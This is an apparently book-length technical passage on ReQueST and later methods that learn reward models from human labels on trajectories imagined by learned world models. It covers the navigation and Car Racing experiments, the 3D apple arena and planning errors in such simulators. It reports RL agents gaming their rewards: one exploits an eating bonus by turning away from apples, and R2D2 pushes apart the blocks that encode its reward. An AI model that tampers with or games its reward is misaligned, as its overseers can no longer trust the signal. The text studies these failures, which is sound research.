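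A weak search rarely reaches the worst errors. In the normal example, the best of 10 candidates is overrated by only 1.1 points, and with heavy-tailed errors a small batch will probably contain no extreme case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument, giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed but wrong objective provably causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the experiments with gold models, the right amount of search is the amount at which the gold score peaks. Developers without a gold model have to find it by asking people to judge the results as the search gets stronger.

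## ReQueST, which asks a person to label the best and worst predicted trajectories

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) searches for the trajectories a reward model rates highest and lowest before any agent does, and has a person correct what it finds. Reddy and colleagues released it in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They assume that nobody has written down the rewards, how the environment works or which states are unsafe, and that the only guide is a person whose time is expensive. In earlier methods, people judged what an agent had already done. In Leike and Reddy's example, a mobile robot would then have to drive into a ditch before anyone could label the ditch as unsafe.

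### The steps of the algorithm

ReQueST starts from recordings of behaviour without rewards, such as random driving. Two models learn from them. One describes the states in which an episode can begin, and the other is the dynamics model. Together they give the likelihood of a whole trajectory:

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_{t} \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first term is low if the trajectory starts somewhere implausible, and each later term is low if a state does not follow from the previous state and action. The pair is a generative model, so it can produce new trajectories as well as score existing ones. In Car Racing, an autoencoder compresses each image to 32 numbers and can also generate an image from any 32 numbers, while a recurrent network predicts the next 32.

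The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers. Each one takes a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) and outputs the probabilities that it is good, neutral or unsafe. The classifiers need the whole transition because a single image cannot show whether the car has just reached a new patch of road or is standing still on an old one. The predicted reward uses the average of the four classifiers' probabilities.

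In each round of the loop that follows, an optimiser builds a trajectory, the program displays it, and the user labels each transition. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the four classifiers on the full set, and the optimiser uses the retrained classifiers in its next search. Correcting a network's output in one place can change it elsewhere, so each round may find a maximum in a new place. The loop ends when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

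The agent acts only after the reward model is finished, and it chooses its actions by model-predictive control. At each step, it uses the dynamics model and the reward model to find the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. It doesn't need to learn by trial and error, so it can start the real task as soon as the reward model is ready.

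### Four kinds of query

Every query maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, and ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. In a reward-maximising query, $J$ is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory. ReQueST uses these queries to find false positives.

A reward-minimising query uses the same sum with its sign reversed. It can reveal false negatives, but Leike and Reddy want it mainly to collect examples of unsafe states inside the simulator. Such states may be rare in ordinary behaviour, and a classifier that has seen few examples of a class is unlikely to recognise it.

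The third version of $J$ measures disagreement in the ensemble. For each transition it takes the average divergence between one classifier's probabilities, $p_i$, and the average probabilities of all four, $\bar p$:

$$J(\tau) = \sum_t \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

Suppose two of the four classifiers give a transition a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, with the remaining probability on "good". The average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.37 nats. If all four give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. More labels would probably resolve the disagreement in the first case. In the second, the classifiers may have learned that such transitions are unsafe half the time, and another label would add little information.

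The fourth version, novelty, rewards distance from the trajectories already in the labelled data. It is the crudest of the four and the only one that does not depend on the reward model. It can therefore find a trajectory to which all four classifiers wrongly give a middling reward, if that trajectory is far from the labelled ones. However, many novel states don't matter to the task.

With a fully trained reward model in Car Racing, the query for disagreement shows the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. That makes sense because the correct label changes within a few pixels there. The query for novelty shows the car standing still, perhaps because it rarely did so for 50 steps in the recordings.

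### How realistic a query should be

The constant $\lambda$ determines how closely a query has to follow the generative model. If $\lambda$ is zero, the optimiser can set the states and actions to whatever raises $J$, so a car can be on the road in one frame and far out on the grass in the next. If $\lambda$ is very large, each state has to match the dynamics model's prediction, so the optimiser in effect chooses only the actions.

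A simplified case shows what happens in between. Suppose the dynamics model predicts the next position with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that moving the state a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the prediction raises $J$ by $g\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants, the optimiser maximises

$$g\varepsilon - \lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{g\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

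On a map one unit wide, with $g = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a $\lambda$ of 1 allows a deviation of 0.05, which is half a standard deviation and hardly noticeable to a viewer. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 allows a jump across half the map. The deviation also grows with $g$, so the constraint allows the largest deviations where the reward model's output is steepest. A $\lambda$ that keeps queries realistic in one round may not do so after retraining.

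Unrealistic queries are useful because they can ask about states that no recorded behaviour reaches, and an agent may one day start from such a state. Whether a person can answer them depends on what a state looks like. In a navigation task, a state is a position, so a person can read any pair of coordinates as a point on the map. The Car Racing autoencoder, however, learned to draw only from the 32-number codes of real images, and most sets of 32 numbers don't correspond to any real image. When the optimiser could choose those numbers freely, the pictures became incomprehensible. Reddy and colleagues therefore took the starting states from real data and constrained the transitions, so that each query began with a recognisable scene and developed from it.

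On the project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues compare "realistic" and "informative" settings of $\lambda$ for Car Racing. In most of the informative queries, the car behaves much as it does in the realistic ones but pursues the objective more aggressively. The exception is the query for novelty, in which the car heads for the white void beyond the boundary of the map. The void is unlike anything in the labelled data, but driving well doesn't require a label for it. The best setting differed between tasks, so a developer who uses ReQueST on a new problem has to find $\lambda$ by experiment.

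*CRED* (2026), a method for learning from comparisons between trajectories, extends the idea of letting the optimiser choose the situation as well as the behaviour. It also searches over the design of the environment. For each candidate environment, it samples several reward functions from its current probability distribution and generates trajectories from them. Two reward functions may produce the same route in one environment and different routes in another, and a person's choice reveals which function is closer to the truth only when the routes differ.

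### A trap that training never reaches

The clearest demonstration of ReQueST uses a square map with a circular goal nearer the lower left and a circular trap nearer the upper right. Transitions into the goal are good and earn a reward of 1, those into the trap are unsafe and earn −10, and all others are neutral. The agent starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0), in the training environment and in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), in the test, where the trap is close by and the goal is further away.

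An agent that gathers its own data in the training environment finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to explore further, so all its labels come from the lower left. These labels change from neutral to good as the agent moves up and to the right, and a network can fit them perfectly while extending that pattern to the far corner.

To see the effect in numbers, let $d$ be the sum of the two coordinates, ignore the unsafe class for now, and suppose that the network has learned

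$$p(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(10\,(d - 0.7)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. At the start, where $d = 0$, the probability is about 0.001. In a goal at $d = 0.9$ it is 0.88. Both fit the labels well. But the probability keeps rising past the goal, and at the far corner, where $d = 2$, it is 0.999998. A search for the highest predicted reward therefore goes to the corner and not to the goal.

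Reddy and colleagues observed this in their first reward-maximising queries, which lay beyond the goal, up and to the right, in states where there was nothing to gain. The simulated user labelled them neutral. In the example above, that label gives a loss of 13, about a hundred times the 0.13 from a correctly labelled state in the goal, so it has a strong effect on training. The straight-line rule can no longer fit the data, and the network has to learn a boundary on the far side of the goal. One label may not be enough, because the next maximum can lie a little higher or further to the right, but each round shrinks the region where the error can remain, and the reward hack is gone by the time an agent acts.

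A search for high reward finds the trap only by chance. Queries for novelty and disagreement spread over the rest of the map, and once one of them has landed in the trap, reward-minimising queries can sample that region again and help to locate the trap's edges.

With labels from all four kinds of query, the reward model correctly identified every unsafe state and the agent never crashed in the test. The two baselines never encountered the trap during training, and their agents failed 75% of the time. One baseline used labels on random trajectories. The other used labels on trajectories that maximised predicted reward from the usual starting corner, so searching for high reward was not enough when the search could start only where training did.

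Avoiding the trap was easier than completing the task. In Leike and Reddy's chart, the ReQueST agent's success rate fluctuates between roughly 60% and 80%, even where its crash rate is close to zero. In the remaining episodes, the agent neither crashed nor reached the goal. The penalty for unsafe states may be part of the reason. A transition with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing, so a little remaining doubt about the area around the trap is enough to keep an agent off the route it needs.

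A "trajectory" in this experiment is also only a single step, consisting of a position, a move and the next position. With $\lambda$ at zero, the optimiser picks a point on the map for the person to label. Labelling a few hundred points on a regular grid would probably have located both circles too. The experiment shows clearly how a label at the maximum corrects a reward hack, but it gives little evidence of how hard such maxima are to find when the search has to compose 50 steps of images.

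### Learning about danger without visiting it

Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, disputed Reddy and colleagues' claim that ReQueST can learn about unsafe states without visiting them. In the experiments, the dynamics model learned from a random policy, which will certainly enter unsafe states. Recordings of careful experts would avoid that problem, but a generative model trained only on safe behaviour gives probability only to safe behaviour, so it will not generate accidents for a person to label. Shah thought the model was unlikely to generalise correctly to states it had never seen. Without that generalisation, the agent would either imitate the experts or eventually run into a danger that its reward model had never learned about.

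The objection is weaker on the 2D map, because an optimiser can output the trap's coordinates even if no recording goes there, and the user knows what is at those coordinates. It is strong in Car Racing, where a network trained without images of grass under the wheels has no basis for drawing it, let alone predicting how the car would slide. Lowering $\lambda$ does not help, because it lets the search depart from the generative model's predictions without expanding what the model can draw.

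Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) openly accept the need for recordings of unsafe states in their successor method, described in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They write that the recordings should include past failures or staged accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups in place of porcelain ones. Where the real accident would be a catastrophe, they suggest recording states close to it, such as a car near a cliff. This is a more modest and more believable claim than that unsafe states are never visited. Somebody has to visit some of them under controlled conditions so that the agent doesn't have to discover them by itself.

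### Car Racing

Car Racing tests whether the method still works when states are images, and ReQueST again did better than both baselines. Its agent's reward peaked near 1,700 in Leike and Reddy's chart, while both baselines stayed under 1,000. An agent earns 10 points for each new patch of road, so the gap is roughly 70 patches or more.

Using the same scoring, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a reference agent by ordinary trial and error in the real game, with access to the game's rewards. It scored higher, at about 2,800, but took roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other respects, but ReQueST seems to have given up a good part of the achievable score to avoid those steps.

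### What happened when parts were missing

Reddy and colleagues also removed one kind of query at a time. In Car Racing, performance suffered most without the reward-minimising queries. This is a little surprising, because the penalty for leaving the road is only 1 point and a new patch is worth 10, so a classifier that confused grass with old road would misjudge each step by only 1 point. The queries probably help indirectly. A drive that leaves the road as fast as possible yields labels on both sides of the edge, and a classifier that can locate the edge helps keep the car on the road, where the new patches are.

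In 2D navigation, leaving out only the reward-maximising queries did no harm, even though they had exposed the reward hack beyond the goal. This is possible because the map is small and queries for novelty or disagreement also land beyond the goal, where they get the same neutral labels. Removing one kind of query measures only what the other three cannot replace. A direct search for the maximum might be harder to do without on a map with more dimensions, where novelty queries would have far more empty space to cover. The experiment does not settle that, and Leike and Reddy conclude only that the usefulness of each kind of query depends on the task and on how many labels there already are.

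The most important comparison varied the test conditions and kept the queries the same. When the agent started from the same states in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. This follows from where it collects labels. If the agent will only ever start in the lower left corner, labels from the upper right don't help, and ordinary behaviour already covers what the agent will meet. The description of the published code, *ReQueST*, lists better query efficiency among the method's advantages. On this evidence, that advantage exists only where the agent will face situations that the training environment doesn't offer. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim of better transfer to environments with different starting states.

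Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the danger in the navigation test where only a query that ignored the usual starting states could find it, so the test was close to a best case for ReQueST. The test is still reasonable, because developers often deploy agents in situations they failed to include in training. But it doesn't show how often the extra coverage would be worth the effort.

The experiments also used only three random seeds, so each was run three times from different random starting points. If ReQueST and a baseline were equally good, all three ReQueST runs would still beat all three baseline runs by chance one time in 20. Three seeds are adequate for a gap as wide as 0% crashes against 75%, but they are weak evidence for the smaller differences in the ablations, and the ranking of the four kinds of query could well change with more runs.

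### Labels from a program and labels from a person

All the labels came from simulated users. This makes little difference on the navigation map, where a program can check whether a point lies inside a circle. In Car Racing, the game can score a real drive but not an imaginary one, which consists only of images. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user was therefore itself a reward model, trained on many expert and random drives. Its labels were only as accurate as its approximation of the game's scoring rule. An optimised query can produce an image that this model and the one being trained misjudge in the same way, and the label would then confirm the error. The final scores are still sound, since they come from driving in the real game.

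A simulated user also labels anything it receives, including images too smeared for a person to judge. The experiments could therefore measure how much information is lost by making trajectories more realistic, but not how much the added realism reduces human confusion. The best value of $\lambda$ may be higher for a person than for the simulated user.

Rahtz and colleagues later tried the method with human contractors in a 3D world. Kazantzidis and colleagues returned to Car Racing and ran ReQueST with a person giving the labels. They trained the dynamics model on 600 human drives, most of them careful and some deliberately bad. Individual patches of road were not clearly visible in the simulated frames, so the labeller had to infer whether the car had reached a new one from the accelerator setting and from whether the next bend was getting closer. The labeller could also press a button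 to skip frames that the simulator had garbled.

Building the queries took longer than labelling them. The computer needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to build each 50-step query. The best ReQueST model used 75 queries with 49 labels each, or 3,675 labels in all, which took about four hours of computing and 102 minutes of labelling. A faster machine would shorten the wait, and several queries could run in parallel. But each new round can't start until the last round is labelled, and longer trajectories or more complicated actions would lengthen the search.

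The alternative method replaces the optimiser with a person, who drives in the learned simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds and visits unsafe states on purpose. The labeller then marks clips from those drives with the same three classes. The best model trained this way needed 2,205 labels and about an hour of labelling. Its agent also scored higher than the ReQueST agent, though the evidence is weak ($p = 0.06$ in a one-sided test), and the two did not differ in how much they drove on the grass. The comparison uses ten test drives with only the best model from each method, so it does not show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

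Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the better score to variety. The person's clips averaged 25.64 on a measure of how much the states within a clip differ from one another, while the ReQueST queries averaged 14.38. When they plotted the states on a plane, those from ReQueST formed tight clusters and those from the person's drives spread widely. They accept that ReQueST covered a few regions the person missed, but think these probably correspond to rare situations the agent doesn't need to prioritise.

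That may be right for training a competent driver, but it is less convincing for finding errors, because an optimising agent may bring about a rare situation that has a high predicted reward. A search for extremes is also supposed to cluster, since it returns to where the predictions are highest or lowest. The person at the keyboard visits the situations that people expect to matter. They can't see where the reward model is wrong, and the procedure doesn't lead them there.

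The same experiments suggest how well people judge imaginary driving. Two labellers independently compared 600 pairs of clips from the person's drives, first marking whether each clip was safe. Both skipped 172 of the pairs because of garbled images, ambiguous cases or other problems. When a pair included an unsafe clip and both labellers answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 pairs. When both clips were safe and they had to pick the better drive, they disagreed on 22 of 97. People seem to recognise an accident in a simulated clip quite reliably, but have more trouble ranking two acceptable drives. Optimised queries may be harder to judge than these clips, which came from someone driving normally or making an ordinary mistake.

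Reliable answers about accidents matter a great deal. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified answers to comparisons that involved an unsafe state, the most robust of their methods was somewhat resistant to error rates of up to 10% and broke down beyond 15%. ReQueST learns from class labels instead of comparisons, so its threshold could be different, and the original experiments with simulated users did not test it.

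Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two ways of producing clips by first training a reward model on the person's drives, then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST to catch what the driver missed. This would save the slow search for when it is most likely to be worth the time, because the model would already handle ordinary driving and the trajectories it still wrongly scored highly would be hard for a person to guess.

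## The same method with human contractors in a 3D world

The first experiments with ReQueST (the method that asks a person to label the best and worst predicted trajectories) used recordings of random behaviour and labels from a program. Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the method would still work if people supplied the recordings and labels and the world was harder to predict. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels, and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play.

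In one version of the arena there are no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, which ends the episode. In the other, the agent can reach the mechanism that delivers its reward, which is encoded as the distance between two red blocks. To send a reward of $r$, the program moves one of the blocks so that they are $1 + r$ metres apart. If the agent bumps into that block, the reward is wrong for only one step, because the program then puts the block back, but if it bumps into the other block, the reward stays wrong until the episode ends. Touching either block counts as unsafe.

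Each version has three sizes. The apples out in the open always appear in the same area, so a larger arena leaves more space between them and the edge or the blocks.

### Recordings and reward curves

Most of the resources went into the dynamics model. Twenty contractors, working eight hours each, recorded about 15,000 episodes containing 10 million frames. Their instructions were to stay safe but explore widely instead of just collecting apples. They were to visit every part of the arena, look at things from many angles and sometimes spend most of an episode turning around. Because a keyboard gives only on-or-off commands, the program varied the size of each movement at random, which gave the dynamics model examples of the in-between actions that a gradient search might later try. Training a dynamics model took about two weeks on 8 GPUs, and each of the six arenas needed its own model.

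The labels took ten person-hours. Contractors drew 500 curves in eight hours and another 200 in two. Rahtz and colleagues also report about 90 seconds per curve, or 17.5 hours for all 700, so the ten hours may be an underestimate. Either way, labelling took far less time than recording.

Contractors drew each curve on the scale from −1 to 1 that the reward model learned. The instructions set the value at 0 when no apple was in view, 0.25 for a distant apple, 0.5 for a close one and 1 for one directly in front of the agent. Near the edge or a red block, the curve had to drop straight to −1, even if an apple was also close. Contractors could not use values between −1 and 0. The penalty therefore begins before the accident, in states that a careful person can record.

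A curve has a value for every frame, so the reward model can learn from a clip even if the agent eats nothing. To see how much this matters, Rahtz and colleagues also trained agents with the three classes of the original method, where "good" meant eating an apple. These agents barely managed to eat one apple per episode consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of success.

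### Building the 200 optimised clips

In the first round, the dynamics model generated 500 clips from random actions, and the contractors' curves for these clips trained an initial reward model. In the second round, the program started each clip from a point in a recording that the dynamics model had not trained on. It followed the gradient of the predicted reward back through both networks to adjust the actions, and built 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low.

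The search could change only the actions, and the dynamics model generated every image after the start. This is the strictest form of ReQueST's realism constraint, and it had worked best in Car Racing. Rahtz and colleagues left out the original queries for disagreement and novelty, so variety had to come from the random clips of the first round.

After the second round, the researchers retrained the reward model and let the agent act. The experiment used only one round of optimised clips, which showed the trajectories that the initial reward model rated highest and lowest. The agent used the retrained model, which could rate different trajectories highest and lowest, and contractors never labelled clips optimised to find those.

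For the small cliff-edge arena, Rahtz and colleagues print stills from clips of both kinds and the contractor's curves. They do not report how often a curve contradicted the prediction or describe any particular false positive that the clips exposed. The paper therefore shows that one can build such clips in a 3D world and have a contractor label them, but it reveals little about what the contractor learned from them.

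### The bonus for eating an apple

The drawn curves alone would have taught the agent to stand beside an apple without eating it, because the curve falls to 0 as soon as the agent eats the apple. A plan covers 100 steps, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Standing next to an apple with a predicted reward of 1 per step is therefore worth about 63 over the plan, while eating the apple drops the reward to 0.

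Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating. The agent receives it when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as normally happens when the agent eats an apple.

The agent sometimes found another way to earn it. It walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple left its view and the predicted reward fell sharply. Then it looked back and repeated this. The reward model's predictions were correct, because the instructions called for a curve of 0 whenever no apple was visible. But the model received only one image at a time, so it could not distinguish an apple the agent had eaten from one that was now behind the agent.

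The optimised clips were unlikely to reveal this trick. The bonus depends on crossing two thresholds, so it has no useful gradient, and the search for clips maximised only the learned part of the reward. The agent's planner maximised the learned reward and the bonus together, so contractors never saw a clip optimised for everything the agent was pursuing. Even if they had, more curves would not have solved the problem, because the mistake was in the rule for the bonus.

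### Apples eaten and accidents

At the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate about 1 and fell off in roughly half of its episodes. The main comparison was with R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains in the arena itself. R2D2 received the true rewards, 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall, and learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Larger penalties for falling kept it from learning the task.

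Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording episodes for the dynamics model. Rahtz and colleagues write that they did not try very hard to prevent such mistakes, and that more careful contractors could bring the total close to zero.

That total leaves out some trials in the real arena. The reward model's error on held-out curves predicted the agent's performance poorly, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by deploying agents and measuring how well they did. They acknowledge that nobody could do this for a real-world task. Tuning R2D2 also required extra runs, so the comparison may still be fair. But a developer who wanted almost no accidents would need another way to choose the settings.

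Rohin Shah objected that a dynamics model trained only on safe behaviour cannot generate accidents for a person to label. To address this in another run, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, collected new curves and trained new reward models. The agent was about as safe as before in both versions of the arena.

The result answers the objection for dangers that are visible in advance. Safe recordings still show the edge from nearby, and contractors draw −1 when the agent gets too close, so the reward model can learn to avoid the edge without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some situations change from safe to unsafe almost instantly, such as when a robot is holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. A robot that kept to approved behaviour might never drop the cup, but they do not expect this to work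 everywhere. In their own arena, for example, the blocks stood on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to avoid them.

In the arena with blocks, R2D2 hardly collected any apples. It pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. Because the reward was already at its limit, eating an apple did not change it, so the agent could not learn that apples were rewarding. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though its agent touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff-edge arenas. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of avoiding the blocks in the smaller arenas.

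The ReQueST agent had no reason to push the blocks apart, because its reward came from a network that judged images. The instructions also told the contractors to draw −1 near the blocks, so they knew the blocks were dangerous, whereas R2D2 received no penalty for touching them. The experiment shows that training can go badly wrong when an agent can alter its own reward signal, and that labels on imagined clips avoid this problem if people know what tampering looks like. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

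The ReQueST agent was also slow. One 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to run, with 50 machines simulating and scoring possible plans in parallel.

### Whether the optimised clips helped

The agent's success does not show that the search for extremes contributed to it. The retrained reward model had 200 more labels than the initial one, and any 200 extra labels might have helped. To test the search's contribution, one would compare an agent whose reward model was trained on 500 random and 200 optimised clips with one whose reward model was trained on 700 random clips. Rahtz and colleagues do not report this comparison or the performance of an agent that used only the initial reward model.

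They did train reward models on different fractions of the full set of curves, and the number of apples eaten levelled off after roughly 250 curves. The full set covered both random and optimised clips. If they took the fraction at random, 250 curves would include about 70 from optimised clips, so we can't tell how the agent would have done with none. Optimised clips should also mainly help with rare errors, which might affect safety without changing the average number of apples eaten.

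The best available evidence comes from the original experiments, in which Reddy and colleagues compared optimised queries with trajectories drawn at random from the same generative model. In Car Racing, the agent did significantly better with optimised queries. On the navigation map, the reward model learned faster with them than with labels at random positions. But the optimised queries included all four kinds, so the results don't isolate the effect of the two kinds that Rahtz and colleagues used. The labels also came from a simulated user, and a human might have struggled to label some of the queries.

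The dynamics model benefited from more data over a much wider range of dataset sizes. In a separate test on up to 100,000 recordings of random actions, its error fell smoothly with the number of recordings, approximately as a power law. Even the model trained on all 100,000 produced some blurred and unstable images, and Rahtz and colleagues think its architecture was probably the main limitation.

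### Reward errors and dynamics errors

In the imagined clips, apples could shimmer in and out of existence, and a long clip could dissolve into a jumble of colours. If such a clip has a very high predicted reward, either network could be at fault. Let $o$ be the image that a plan would really lead to and $\hat o$ the image that the dynamics model predicts. The error in the predicted reward then has two parts:

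$$\hat r(\hat o) - r(o) \;=\; \underbrace{\hat r(\hat o) - r(\hat o)}_{\text{reward model}} \;+\; \underbrace{r(\hat o) - r(o)}_{\text{dynamics model}}$$

A contractor sees only the predicted observations $\hat o$, so the contractor's curve provides $r(\hat o)$. Retraining on this curve can correct the reward model's part of the error but not the dynamics model's. The search for the highest predicted reward tends to select plans for which either part is large.

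For example, the dynamics model might generate an apple in front of the agent where the real arena has none. The reward model outputs 0.9 and the contractor also draws 0.9, so the label confirms the prediction even though the plan's true reward is 0. If the contractor suspects a glitch and draws 0 instead, the label matches the plan's true reward but not what the image shows, and the reward model learns to give low scores to apples that are really there. The dynamics model's error remains uncorrected in both cases.

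Rahtz and colleagues had a similar problem with the red blocks. If the first image of an episode did not show the blocks, the dynamics model added some in arbitrary places. The researchers therefore started the agent where the blocks were likely to be in view. Otherwise, a contractor could not have known whether a block that appeared later in a clip had been added by the model or had just come into view, and would have had to draw −1 in both cases.

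The instructions gave contractors fixed rules for unclear cases. They drew a reward of 0 if the picture was too blurry to interpret. When in doubt about a partly visible apple, they treated it as absent, and if an apple vanished and came back, they treated it as a new one. These rules make the labels more consistent, but a plan whose images become too blurry to interpret gets about 0, even if the real agent would fall. That is better than the −1 for a clearly visible edge, so a planner could come to prefer plans whose outcomes the dynamics model cannot render clearly.

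When the agent failed in the real arena, Rahtz and colleagues loaded the situation into the dynamics model to find out which network was responsible. They moved around with the keyboard and watched a graph of the predicted reward. If the apple stayed sharp as they approached but the graph did not rise, the reward model was at fault. If the scene became incoherent, the dynamics model was at fault. They also looked at plans that the agent had considered and rejected. In one episode the agent turned away from an apple in plain sight. Some of its plans led to the apple, but it rejected them because the reward model had not responded to the apple.

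They suspect that poor images caused most of the reward model's mistakes, but they could not rule out that contractors found it hard to draw exact values consistently. Carrying out the same actions in the real arena would show whether the dynamics model had predicted a clip correctly, but if the clip might end in a fall, this would risk the accident that the learned simulator was meant to prevent.

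Kazantzidis and colleagues gave their labellers a skip button so that they didn't have to label garbled clips, but people disagree about which clips are garbled. Of the 210 pairs of clips that at least one of the two labellers skipped, the other labeller answered 38, sometimes because only one of them considered a glitch serious. Skipping also leaves the reward model uncorrected on the garbled images, and an agent that plans with the same dynamics model may encounter them again.

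Poor images don't always lead to poor rewards. When Kazantzidis and colleagues trained their dynamics model on 25 recordings instead of 600, its images barely showed bends in the road, yet the car still drove fairly well, even around bends. Road and grass were still distinguishable in the images, and most of the reward depended on that difference. With only 10 recordings, planning failed and the car could hardly drive.

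### Later labels on imagined trajectories

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) used a person's comparisons between trajectories simulated by a learned dynamics model, instead of curves and classes. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe generating the trajectories by planning in the model, with new ones after each round of answers, as in ReQueST.

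By 2026, researchers were also asking people to judge videos of robots generated by much larger world models, often to estimate how well a robot would perform without running it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, explains that such a video must be judged on both whether the robot succeeds and whether the video is faithful. A video that shows success where the real robot would have failed makes the robot look better than it is.

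*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect. World models generated videos from 240 sequences of robot actions, people judged whether the task succeeded in each video, and a conventional simulator supplied the correct outcome. For the baseline world models, the success rate in the videos was about $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the success rate in the simulator. A robot that succeeded 10% of the time appeared to succeed 18% of the time, and one that succeeded 90% of the time appeared to succeed 91%. The baselines tended to turn failed grasps into successful ones. This is a positive error in the dynamics model's part of the equation above, and labelling the same videos more carefully would not remove it. A world model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

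Labelling the two judgements separately can make the source of an error clearer. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos on six aspects of physical plausibility and, separately, on whether the robot followed its instruction. A language model wrote reasons for each violation, and the annotators checked them. More than 12,000 ratings remained, most of which were used to train a reward model that scores each aspect. Contractors in the apple arena could have used a similar second label to mark images that looked impossible, but this would not have caught every dynamics error, since an invented apple can look plausible.

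People may also judge generated footage differently because they know it is generated. *SC3-Eval* (2026) guards against this by mixing real and generated videos at the same resolution, in random order and without source labels. Annotators apply the same criteria to every video and classify each failure, such as not lifting the object or putting it down in the wrong place. The comparison requires real videos, so it is better suited to evaluating an existing robot than to searching for dangerous situations that nobody wants to stage.

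The work closest to a reward-minimising query is *StressDream* (2026), which steers a world model's predictions towards failure and has people judge whether the task succeeds in the resulting videos. *StressDream* uses human judgements instead of reward models because reward models give continuous scores and need carefully worded prompts before their scores can be read as success or failure. It also uses the steered predictions to retrain a robot, giving demonstrations that still succeed under steering ten times the weight of those that steering turns into failures.

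*World-Gymnast* (2026) replaces the person with GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images. A robot learns by reinforcement learning inside a video world model, and GPT-4o scores each attempt as 0 or 1. The prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artefacts, but no explanation of which ones to ignore. If GPT-4o treats a real failure as an artefact, or an artefact as success, the robot receives a reward for behaviour that would not work outside the simulator.

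## Agents that plan inside a learned simulator

In the apple arena, contractors labelled clips with the highest predicted reward, but nobody checked the agent's plans before it carried them out. An agent that plans inside a learned simulator acts on the plan with the highest predicted reward that its search finds. If that prediction is wrong, the first sign may be that the agent fails.

### Model predictive control

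ReQueST's agents choose actions by model predictive control. They generate many sequences of actions, score them with the learned models, carry out the start of the best one, and then plan again from the state they reach.

Many planners search in several rounds. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of action sequences, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead uses every candidate, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

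Replanning limits how far an error in the dynamics model can grow. Suppose the model misjudges a car's sideways drift by 2 centimetres per step. After 50 steps the car is a metre from where the model predicted, but if the agent observes its position and replans every five steps, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. Replanning cannot undo a fall off a cliff, and it may not help if every new plan repeats the same error. If the dynamics model predicts that the car can drive through a wall, the agent may try again from where it got stuck. Replanning also doesn't correct the reward model, because a new observation shows where the agent is but not how a person would rate that state.

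A longer plan can reach rewards that a short one would miss, but it also gives errors more steps to accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. It defines a dynamics model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that does better in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable once the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. This holds even if the agent chooses only among nearly optimal policies.

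Many such reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore calculates the longest horizon at which no model of a given accuracy can reverse a preference by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, this horizon is

$$H_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

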